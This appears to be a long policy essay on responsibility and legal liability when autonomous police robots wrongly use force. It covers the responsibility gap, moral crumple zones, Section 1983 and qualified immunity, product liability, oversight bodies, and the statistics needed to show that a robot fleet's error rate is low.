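Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently. With ordinary machines, the maker hands control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is responsible.

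Matthias next argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. A lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, and neither could the building's owner. Neither had enough control to deserve blame. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible.

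Part of this argument does not apply to a patrol robot that runs a fixed version of its software, because the robot does not learn on duty. The rest still applies, because nobody can tell from inspecting a neural network everything it will classify as a knife. A department can, however, measure how often the network is wrong. Matthias replies, correctly, that such a statistic cannot rule out a particular error. But a chief who knows that the software mislabels three phones in a hundred as knives, and arms the robot anyway, has accepted that it will spray some harmless people.

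In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that using autonomous weapons in war is wrong because nobody can answer for the deaths they cause. He holds that a war is just only if someone can answer for each death, since killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could choose wrongly, and they control it less the more autonomous it is, so he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. He also argues that the commander is not to blame for a target the machine chose, and that the machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

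Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear the blame themselves. His main example is a drone that, without any targeting error, knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own.

The robot in the car park did make one. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is unpredictable, using it may be close enough to firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot answers for shells that land in the wrong place. By that reasoning, someone can answer for today's robots. Sparrow also argues that when a pilot fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile, it is unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's. The same doubt applies to a human supervisor whose screen shows the word "KNIFE".

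### Three replies to the gap

One reply is that people answer for deploying the machine. Miller, writing for HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, argues that authorities who knew or should have known that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does, even if there is no legal way to hold them accountable. A police chief could have kept the robot in the garage, demanded more certainty before it sprayed or ordered it to retreat first. This reply is harder to apply when the chief took every reasonable precaution and the robots wrong fewer people than officers would. She then answers for taking a risk, but the risk may have been justified. In that case, it seems that nobody is to blame for this man's injury, as with some honest mistakes by careful officers, but that he should still be compensated.

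Others reply that several people can share the blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, assigns it to people along the military chain of command. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, uses the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had needed a waiver of his criminal record to enlist. Before the murders, he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that his superiors were at fault for keeping him on duty, however much blame Green deserves. A manager who has read three reports of robots mistaking phones for knives and sends the robots out again is in a similar position.

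*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous AI may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". For example, if forty people each contributed a little to an error, each can blame the other thirty-nine.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that one person accept responsibility in advance. As a condition of high office, a general or president would sign a "blank check" for whatever the robots did, and would receive the praise as well as the blame. Ships' captains already answer for officers whose actions they did not cause. They argue that the robots should not be deployed unless someone is willing to sign. They don't endorse such weapons. They consider the objection that a new volunteer would sign after each disaster and the killing would resume, but they think repeated disasters would put volunteers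 off.

Agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty. A chief's promises to explain, to pay from the department's budget and to resign are worth having, but they do not make it just for a court to imprison her for an error she neither caused nor could have foreseen.

### The moral crumple zone

The public often blames whoever was nearest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, a human operator who had little control over what happened may take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

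At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators misread the situation and shut off the remaining pumps. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks rather than shut it down to deal with a troublesome pipe. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors and not the designers'.

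Aviation rules can produce the same result. Elish explains that, under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, as the crew of Air France Flight 447 did in 2009, when 228 people died, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have malfunctioned. The maker of a robot that gives its supervisor four seconds to veto an action could likewise argue that the robot worked because it allowed the full four seconds.

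The best-known recent case is less clear-cut. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking. Billeaud and Snow's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, published by Newsday, reports federal safety investigators' conclusion that disabling the braking increased the risk and that Uber relied on the backup driver to intervene instead. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. The article reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was not simply a scapegoat, because video had shown her looking down just before the crash.

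Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer took the blame because the technicians could not have known and inquiries took months to uncover the fault. Elish expects operators to be blamed most often after a sudden, highly publicised accident, when people want an explanation quickly.

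She studied public perceptions, which can influence court judgments, but not the judgments themselves. If the console did not record that the robot's supervisor pressed stop before the robot sprayed, a department could discipline the supervisor for freezing and leave the slow radio link in service.

### Suing the police

In the United States, the sprayed man's main legal recourse against local police is Section 1983, a federal law from 1871. It lets people sue any "person" who violates their federal rights, or causes someone else to violate them, while acting under state authority. A robot is not a person under this law. The man could sue the supervisor, the chief who approved the spray rule, or the city, but each official is liable only for his or her own conduct. Section 1983 does not cover federal agents, such as those who work for ICE, so people they injure mostly have to rely on the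 Federal Tort Claims Act.

His claim of excessive force depends on showing that the robot "seized" him, because the Fourth Amendment covers only searches and seizures. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police had allegedly hidden a lorry across a highway behind a bend to stop a man fleeing in a stolen car, and he died when he hit it. The Supreme Court held that a seizure requires the government to stop someone "through means intentionally applied". The roadblock met that test, but a parked police car that rolled away and pinned a passer-by to a wall would not, because nobody meant it to stop anyone.

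The software chose the man, but the intention that counts is probably the department's, because it sent out a robot with a nozzle to stop people who met its rule. It cannot be the supervisor's, since she tried to prevent the spraying. Officers at a roadblock don't choose the driver in advance either, and the Court said it was enough that the person was stopped by the very thing police had "put in place in order to achieve that result". It also said that a seizure can happen when police stop the wrong person. If the robot sprayed someone because it mistook a phone for a knife, that would therefore probably still be a seizure, but it would not be one if a leaking valve sprayed a passer-by.

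A lawyer for the city could argue that the spray was meant to drive the man away, not to hold him. Under *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), the test is whether the conduct objectively shows an intent to restrain. If it does not, the man would have to prove under a different part of the Constitution that the government's behaviour "shocks the conscience", which is much harder. No court appears to have decided such a case about an autonomous robot.

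If the spraying was a seizure, the court would apply the reasonable-force test, and individual defendants would then claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Courts often require an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of *Baxter v. Bracey* (2018), in which a man sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that officers could not do this to a suspect who was lying down. The man lost because the court did not think the two cases were similar enough.

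Each new sensor or weapon on a robot could give a court another reason to set earlier cases aside. The usual justification for immunity is that officials need room for reasonable mistakes. In 2021, Justice Clarence Thomas asked why officials who have time to make calculated choices should get the same protection as an officer who has to decide in an instant. A chief approving a spray rule has that time, but courts still give such officials the same protection.

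Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely that its employee broke the law. An officer's punch can be hard to connect to a policy. The connection may be easier to show for robots, because someone in authority adopted the 80 per cent confidence level at which every robot in the fleet sprays.

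The city would reply that its policy was to spray people who were holding knives, which may be lawful, and that the vision software made the mistake. The man would then have to show that officials were deliberately indifferent to the danger, and courts usually require a pattern of similar violations as proof. The first person a robot mistakes for someone with a knife may therefore recover nothing under Section 1983, but a person sprayed after nine such mistakes has a good case if the logs record them. The man might also sue under state law for battery or negligence, although many states limit such claims against public bodies.

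### Suing a private guard company

If the robot belonged to a security company, a constitutional claim would usually fail because the company was not acting for the government. But a guard may count as acting for the government if a sheriff has given them police powers, and so may a company if police have handed over part of their job to it. Public money alone is not enough, so the state funding for the school drones at Deltona would not settle whether their pilots were acting for the government.

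The man would more often sue for negligence. He would have to prove that the company owed him reasonable care and that its failure to take that care injured him. Evidence might include a wet lens that nobody cleaned, or a supervisor with too many robots to watch. In one respect he is worse off than if a human guard had sprayed him, because employers are normally liable for their employees' careless acts even if the employer did nothing wrong, and a robot is not an employee. If the error was in the software, he has to trace it to a person's carelessness.

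He could also claim battery, because the company set up a device to spray people. The burglar in *Katko v. Briney* made that claim after a spring gun shot him. A human guard could answer that he honestly and reasonably thought he saw a knife. It is unclear who could say that for the company when no guard looked at the man's hand.

### Suing the maker

Under American law, a product can be defective because the unit departs from its design, the design is unreasonably dangerous, or the warnings are inadequate. This robot worked as designed, so the man would probably argue that the design was defective, and in many states he would need to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A replay could help him by showing that the robot would not have sprayed if the threshold had been 90 per cent. The maker might respond that the department chose 80 per cent, and that a higher threshold would leave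 more victims of real knife attacks without help.

Isaacs and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to what went wrong. If police use a working robot maliciously, they should pay. If the robot malfunctions during a suitable task, courts might presume that the maker was at fault. If it completes the task in a harmful way that nobody expected, the police and the maker might both pay. The robot's mistake about the phone is mainly a malfunction, but police accepted the threshold and the four-second veto, so they should probably share the cost.

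They would also make operators more liable the more autonomous their robots are, although the usual proposal for self-driving cars is to shift liability from the driver to the maker. They reason that cars mostly judge where objects are, which machines do well, while police robots must judge whether a person is a threat. Greater liability would discourage departments from automating those judgements.

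Proving a defect in software is expensive. The legal scholar Bryan Casey has proposed adapting an old rule that lets courts infer carelessness from the nature of an accident. If the robot's data suggested faulty code and the injured person had not been careless, the maker would have to produce evidence in its defence.

The European Union has gone further in Directive 2024/2853, its new law on defective products. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and it expressly counts software as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update under its control. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Courts can also presume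 a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, however long they stay in use. The directive covers only claims against makers and others in the supply chain, so a claim against the police force that used the robot still depends on national law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI.

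### Criminal charges

Criminal liability is the least likely outcome. Most assault charges require that the accused meant to hurt the victim or recklessly ignored the risk, and the federal crime of violating a person's civil rights under official authority requires wilfulness. A programmer who made an honest mistake meets neither test. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that no user, developer or deployer fully controls an autonomous agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them.

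Military law can hold commanders responsible for crimes they should have known their troops were committing. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that this still leaves a gap in accountability, because a machine may act so fast that the commander gets no warning before the harm. The argument is weaker for a fleet that repeats its mistakes. A manager who hid reports of earlier sprayings and kept the robots on patrol could be reckless, and prosecutors would have documents to prove it.

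### Five proposed repairs

**A named senior officer would sign for each deployment.** For the car park robot, that would include its spray rule and the number of robots each supervisor watches. The man would know who owed him an explanation, and the signature would help to show which official caused the violation. But the signer could become another crumple zone, blamed for software she had no means of judging. A department could reduce this risk by giving her independent test results and the power to withdraw the robot, and forbidding her to pass the job to a junior.

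**Removing immunity.** Under the Policing Project's suggestion, the man would no longer need an earlier case about a robot and a phone, but he would still have to prove recklessness or negligence. Removing immunity from individuals could also expose the supervisor to a lawsuit over a countdown she barely controlled, although police departments usually pay such judgments for their officers. New Mexico avoided this problem in 2021 by letting people sue the public body itself for civil-rights violations, without qualified immunity as a defense.

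Sinclair favours **liability without fault** for lethal errors by autonomous police machines, but this would not help a man who had been sprayed. Isaacs and colleagues propose a broader fund, modelled on the American programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. Makers and buyers would finance it through a charge on each product, which regulators would adjust for the product's safety features and past claims. The man could apply without proving negligence or overcoming immunity.

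Unlike a vaccine, a robot equipped to use force sometimes injures people lawfully and on purpose. The fund would have to decide whether a spraying was wrongful, or it would also compensate a man who really did attack someone with a knife. A workable rule might be to pay when force would have been unlawful on the true facts. The man with the phone would then be paid, however reasonable the mistake was. Critics could still object that a department with a large budget might treat these payments as the price of spraying people.

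Compulsory insurance would ensure that an injured person is paid even if a small guard company has no money to pay a judgment. An insurer might also insist on a stricter threshold. But premiums reflect what insurers expect to pay, which can be much less than the harm. Suppose a fleet of a hundred robots wrongly sprays one person a week, and each person deserves $20,000 in compensation. The harm comes to $10,400 per robot a year. If nine in ten claims fail because of immunity or problems of proof, expected payments fall to $1,040 per robot, which removes most of the pressure to fix the software. Insurance therefore works best alongside a change in who can claim.

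A rule could require courts to presume that a missing record was unfavourable to whoever failed to keep it. A court would then presume that the saved image showed a phone if the department had lost it, and that the supervisor pressed stop in time if the maker's console had not logged her command. American federal courts can already presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable, but only when a party lost it deliberately to keep it from the other side. That intent is difficult to prove when the party that lost the evidence controls the files.

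Records are also lost by accident, and an attacker might smash the recorder and claim that it would have cleared him. The rule would need an exception for damage that the claimant caused, and it should let the department rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as footage from a fixed camera. The rule would not help the man if the record survived and the law still excused the mistake. But it would place little burden on a department that keeps good records, and it would give a department with a damaging record a reason to preserve it.

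## Whether finding an error leads to correction

Supporters of after-the-fact review assume that someone will fix the mistakes it reveals. But a city can pay the injured man's medical bills without changing the robot's software. Correction needs a separate procedure and someone with the power to enforce it.

### From a confirmed error to a fix

Suppose a reviewer confirms that a robot sprayed a man because it mistook his phone for a knife. The department should first secure the event record, a copy of the software and any footage from nearby cameras, which may be overwritten within days. It should then tell the man about the error, because he may not know that the robot misread his phone, and deadlines for claims against public bodies can be as short as a few months.

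Suspension should come next, before anyone knows the cause. Investigators can then replay the encounter, and engineers can write a correction and test it. They should also search older records for the same mistake. The department has to install the correction on every affected robot, including any in storage or out for repair.

A public report helps other police forces as well as residents. If a neighboring county owns the same model, its robots probably have the same fault. The report should describe the fault, state how many robots and people it affected, and give the date when the last robot received the correction.

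### One fault in a hundred robots

Robots of the same model share their software, so if one misinterprets an image, the others probably will too. The fleet of a hundred robots described earlier wrongly sprayed an average of one person a week. If the department withdrew only the robot whose mistake it had found, the average would fall to 0.99 people a week.

Some faults affect only one robot, such as a cracked lens or a leaking valve. But nobody can be sure of that on the first day, so it is safer by default to suspend every robot with the same software and return the unaffected ones to service later. The department could disable only the spray and let the robots keep patrolling, warning people and calling for help.

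This default could leave some victims of attacks without protection. Even a fleet that wrongs fewer people than officers do will make mistakes, so a strict rule could keep its spray switched off for much of the year. A department should therefore decide in advance what would let the robots return to service, such as a correction that passes tests on the original recording and on similar scenes.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose automatic suspension for robots that work in care homes and warehouses, so that no manager has to make an awkward decision. A near-miss or minor injury would suspend a robot's permission to do a task, and an injury that needed treatment would revoke it and trigger a mandatory report. However, each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site, so if one robot in a police fleet of 100 injured someone, the other 99 would keep working. Police would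 need to tie permission to the software version as well.

Aviation regulators already suspend whole aircraft models. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after the same flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Regulators grounded the model worldwide only after the second crash. Grounding it after the first would have saved the 157 people on the second aircraft.

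### The Policing Project's rules

The Policing Project proposes ten accountability rules for police robots. For each deployment, police would disclose the type of incident, what the robot did, what data it collected and how the incident ended. They would normally announce in advance where patrol robots would go and why. Human operators would decide how a robot interacts with people, and the system would log their commands automatically.

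State attorneys general or inspectors general would carry out routine audits, and independent testers would check robots against safety standards. Vendors would have to be able to disable a robot, or one of its features, if police used it unlawfully or broke the terms of sale. To enforce the rules, legislators could either let injured people sue or create an independent body with the power to provide redress.

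These rules assume that people make the important decisions, so a department that allowed autonomous force would also need the fuller event record. The disclosure list does not specifically include confirmed errors or the dates they were corrected.

A vendor's power to disable its robots remotely is meant to stop misuse, but it could also stop a faulty model within minutes. The vendor may hesitate to use it against a paying customer, or to admit that its product is defective. A remote off switch also gives hackers a target. It would be safer to let a regulator order the vendor to use the switch, and to design the switch so that it can only turn the spray off.

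### Police investigators and outside investigators

When a police department investigates its own robot, the investigators may report to the chief who bought it. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American aviation accidents and also examined the fatal Uber crash, is independent of airlines, manufacturers and the aviation regulator. It publishes the causes it finds, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers supply engineers for its investigations, but the board writes the conclusions. It can only recommend changes, which the regulator can then order.

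A similar board for robots could compare reports from many cities and notice a fault that each police department had seen only once. Disciplinary and criminal inquiries would still be needed, since a department may have misused a robot that worked properly.

California's experience shows that independent investigation does not ensure correction. A law signed in 2020 made the state attorney general responsible for investigating certain fatal police shootings. WTOP's *How a George Floyd-inspired California law accidentally weakened police accountability* (2026), a CalMatters investigation, found that these cases take an average of nearly two years and five months. Attorney General Rob Bonta had promised to finish each within a year, but none of the 41 closed cases met that target. His office has not prosecuted any officer or referred one for discipline. That may be the right result in many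 cases, but after three years the state can no longer bar an officer from police work. Bonta blames a lack of money, and the legislature provided only about half of the $26 million requested. Local police often stop investigating once the state takes over.

Recommendations from investigations also come late. In May 2022, San Francisco officers shot dead two men, one of whom was holding a knife over the other. The state's report came out in March 2026, according to Davis Vanguard's *Report Clears SFPD Officers in Fatal 2022 Shooting of Two Men* (2026). It found no basis for prosecution but recommended training officers to put one person in charge of giving commands, because several had shouted at once. If a fleet of robots kept wrongly spraying one person a week, it would spray about 125 more people during an average state investigation.

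### Who controls the footage

Outside investigators also need the recordings, and police departments usually control them. ProPublica investigated how New York's police handled body-camera footage up to December 2023. The cameras first recorded a killing by officers in 2017, when police shot Miguel Richards in his bedroom while he held a small folding knife. The department's investigators called the shooting justified, but they found that Richards had been contained and posed no immediate danger, and that two officers had acted without a supervisor's permission. They recommended disciplinary charges. The commissioner overruled them and docked the officers three vacation days for stopping to get pizza on the way.

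Two years later, an officer killed Kawaski Trawick in similar circumstances. The city's civilian review board asked for the footage, but the department withheld it for more than a year and a half. State law requires disciplinary cases to begin within 18 months. A police judge had "serious doubts" about the officer's decisions but recommended no discipline because the board had missed the deadline.

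In nearly one case in five, the department told the board that footage did not exist when it did. In 2020 the department promised to publish footage of critical incidents within 30 days, but it met that deadline in only two of 380 incidents. Privacy can also be a reason to withhold recordings. ProPublica reports that in another case seven cameras recorded parts of an encounter in which an officer slammed a young man to the ground and caused a brain bleed. The department withheld almost all of the footage because a minor's face appeared in some of it, although blurring the face would have protected the child.

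Elsewhere, a year and a half after 79 killings, police had released footage of 33. ProPublica requested the other 46 recordings. Agencies refused or ignored 26 requests, asked for fees of up to nearly $16,000 in 14 cases, and eventually provided six recordings free.

More recent cases suggest that these problems continue:

- In Suffolk County, New York, an oversight body found that officers had broken camera rules in more than half of the internal investigations it reviewed, according to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers*.
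- Police in Burlington, Vermont, withheld footage of a March 2026 protest from the city's own police commission until 20 April. Commissioners say the department gave no legal basis, as Bradley (2026), in *Burlington Police Commission raises concerns about delay in releasing body camera video*, reports.
- In Buffalo, security footage showed officers leaving their shifts in the police camera room early. The department upheld charges against eight of them but imposed no discipline, according to BTPM's *Buffalo police oversight panel questions bodycam gaps, lack of discipline* (2026).

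A robot would solve part of the problem, because it can start recording without anyone remembering to press a button. It would not change who holds the files or who decides on discipline. Chicago gives its civilian investigators direct access to police footage, and they have used it to get officers fired. In New York, access to footage roughly doubled the chance that investigators could decide a complaint on its merits. A department with armed robots should give investigators the same direct access, and should not be able to delay a case past its deadline by withholding records.

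### San Francisco's drones

San Francisco voters approved Proposition E in March 2024, giving police more freedom to use drones. In *EFF to San Francisco Police*, Lipton and Hussain (2026) wrote in September of that year that the police had since expanded drone use beyond their documented policy and evaded local and state oversight.

According to the San Francisco Public Defender's *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), a letter that EFF also signed, the Board of Supervisors had approved drones for vehicle pursuits, active criminal investigations and a list of other uses that did not include patrol. Police drone deployments then rose from roughly 350 to about 1,122 in 2025, and some of them were patrols. The board approved the annual report describing these flights in the summer of 2026. The letter argues that state law required approval by ordinance, not resolution,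 before the new uses began.

The signatories oppose the policy, and no court appears to have ruled on their argument. KQED reported that when critics earlier said the drone programme broke the same state law, the police chief replied that the department believed it was complying. Even if the critics are right, the law has "no real enforcement mechanism", according to EFF. After EFF complained about the drone purchases, the attorney general's office sent police agencies a bulletin reminding them of their duties.

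The San Francisco Police Department's new drone order leaves much of the checking to the police. The June draft, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), makes the programme's own manager responsible for ensuring that any audits take place. The department's *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses* records nine recommendations from the city's civilian police watchdog. Police rejected eight, including one for scheduled updates on the programme's effectiveness, and said that monthly flight logs already showed its usefulness. They moved the ninth, on criteria for audits, to an internal order.

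48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026) reports that the Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the department, at first resisted the order. The commission approved a version in October with one dissenting vote, according to CBS News' *San Francisco Police Commission meets over drone-related privacy issues*. The approved rules prohibit general surveillance and set guidelines for protests, according to KTVU's *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say*. They do not include the warrant requirement some residents wanted, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026).

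The draft order forbids using drones "as a force option", so this dispute is about surveillance. The same sequence would do more harm with armed robots. If a city allowed spray only against violent attackers and police also used it on trespassers, a yearly report might not reveal this until they had been doing so for months.

The same department has also corrected an error it found itself. An internal audit showed that out-of-state and federal agencies had improperly accessed its number-plate cameras. CBS News' *San Francisco tightens rules on automated license plate reader cameras* reports that, months later, the city cut the period for which police can access the data from 12 months to 30 days and required officers to link every search to an incident. State law clearly prohibited the sharing and the mayor backed the change, while the argument about drone patrols had neither a clear law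 nor the mayor's support behind it.

### Notifying legislatures

Under an October 2026 proposal, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, legislators would learn about autonomous systems much sooner. The proposal concerns states' offensive cyber weapons, but its method could apply to police. A government would have to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising such a system. The notice would identify the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. Committee members could question the technical reviewers in private, because a written assurance is easier to fake than consistent answers to follow-up questions.

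The researchers examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The possible exception is the US congressional intelligence committees, and only for operations under intelligence law. Several of the other bodies may see secret material, but the laws that give them this access exclude particular operations. In Australia, the exclusion covers past, current and proposed operations. Canada's rule is more promising because a minister who blocks the review of an ongoing operation must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

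Most decisions about police robots are not secret in this way, so a city council could adopt the idea more easily. It could require notice within 72 hours of a chief authorising a new weapon, a new spray rule or a major software update, and then question the people who tested it. The researchers acknowledge that if the duty to give notice begins only when officials make a formal finding, officials can avoid it by never making one. The duty should therefore begin with the authorisation.

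### What a clean record proves

A department may want to end a suspension, or relax its supervision, because the robots have gone months without a known error. Suppose reviewers examine 300 uses of force and find none that were wrongful. If the true rate of wrongful use is *p*, and the uses are independent, the chance of 300 sound uses in a row is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A fleet that wrongs one person in every hundred it sprays has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no wrongful sprayings in 300 cases. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 300 clean cases therefore cannot rule out error rates below about 1 per cent.

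Reviewers also miss mistakes. If they recognise only 70 per cent of wrongful uses, the true rate could be about 1.4 per cent (1% ÷ 0.7).

| Uses reviewed, none found wrongful | Highest plausible rate, perfect reviewers | Highest plausible rate, reviewers who recognise 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.43% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.14% |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 uses of force with perfect reviewers, or about 4,300 with the imperfect ones. A fleet that uses force 300 times a month would need about 10 months in the first case and more than 14 in the second.

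The calculation also holds only if future encounters resemble past ones. If only 30 of the 300 uses happened in rain, perfect reviewers could rule out only rates above about 9.5 per cent for rainy nights. A department that tested its robots through a dry summer would know little about how they would behave in a wet November.

Under Eide and Holt's scheme, a robot could earn more autonomy after 400 supervised hours if people had to intervene no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours. By the same arithmetic, 400 hours is too short to show that a robot meets this limit. Even if nobody had to intervene in that time, the true rate could still be 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Showing that the robot met the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt say that their thresholds are proposals and that nobody has validated them yet.

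### When the software changes

A software update weakens the earlier evidence because the 300 clean cases came from the old version. An engineer who retrains the vision network to recognise wet phones may make it worse at recognising umbrellas. Changing the loudspeaker's volume matters much less than retraining. The department has to judge how much of the record still applies after each update. After retraining, the safest assumption is that very little does.

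This creates a conflict between correcting errors and proving safety. If the manufacturer updates the vision software every month, no version will reach 3,000 uses. Delaying a correction to build a longer record would leave people exposed to a known fault.

Engineers can recover some of the evidence by replaying old encounters through the new version. Eide and Holt's scheme includes a mode in which a robot's behaviour changes only through numbered releases that engineers have tested for new faults. If the new version makes the same decision as the old one in each of the 300 recorded cases, engineers have some reason to trust it in similar cases. By the same calculation, it could still decide differently in up to about 1 per cent of them.

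Those 300 recordings show only people whom the old version sprayed. Engineers also need to replay thousands of encounters in which it sprayed no one, to check that the updated version would not spray the people in them.
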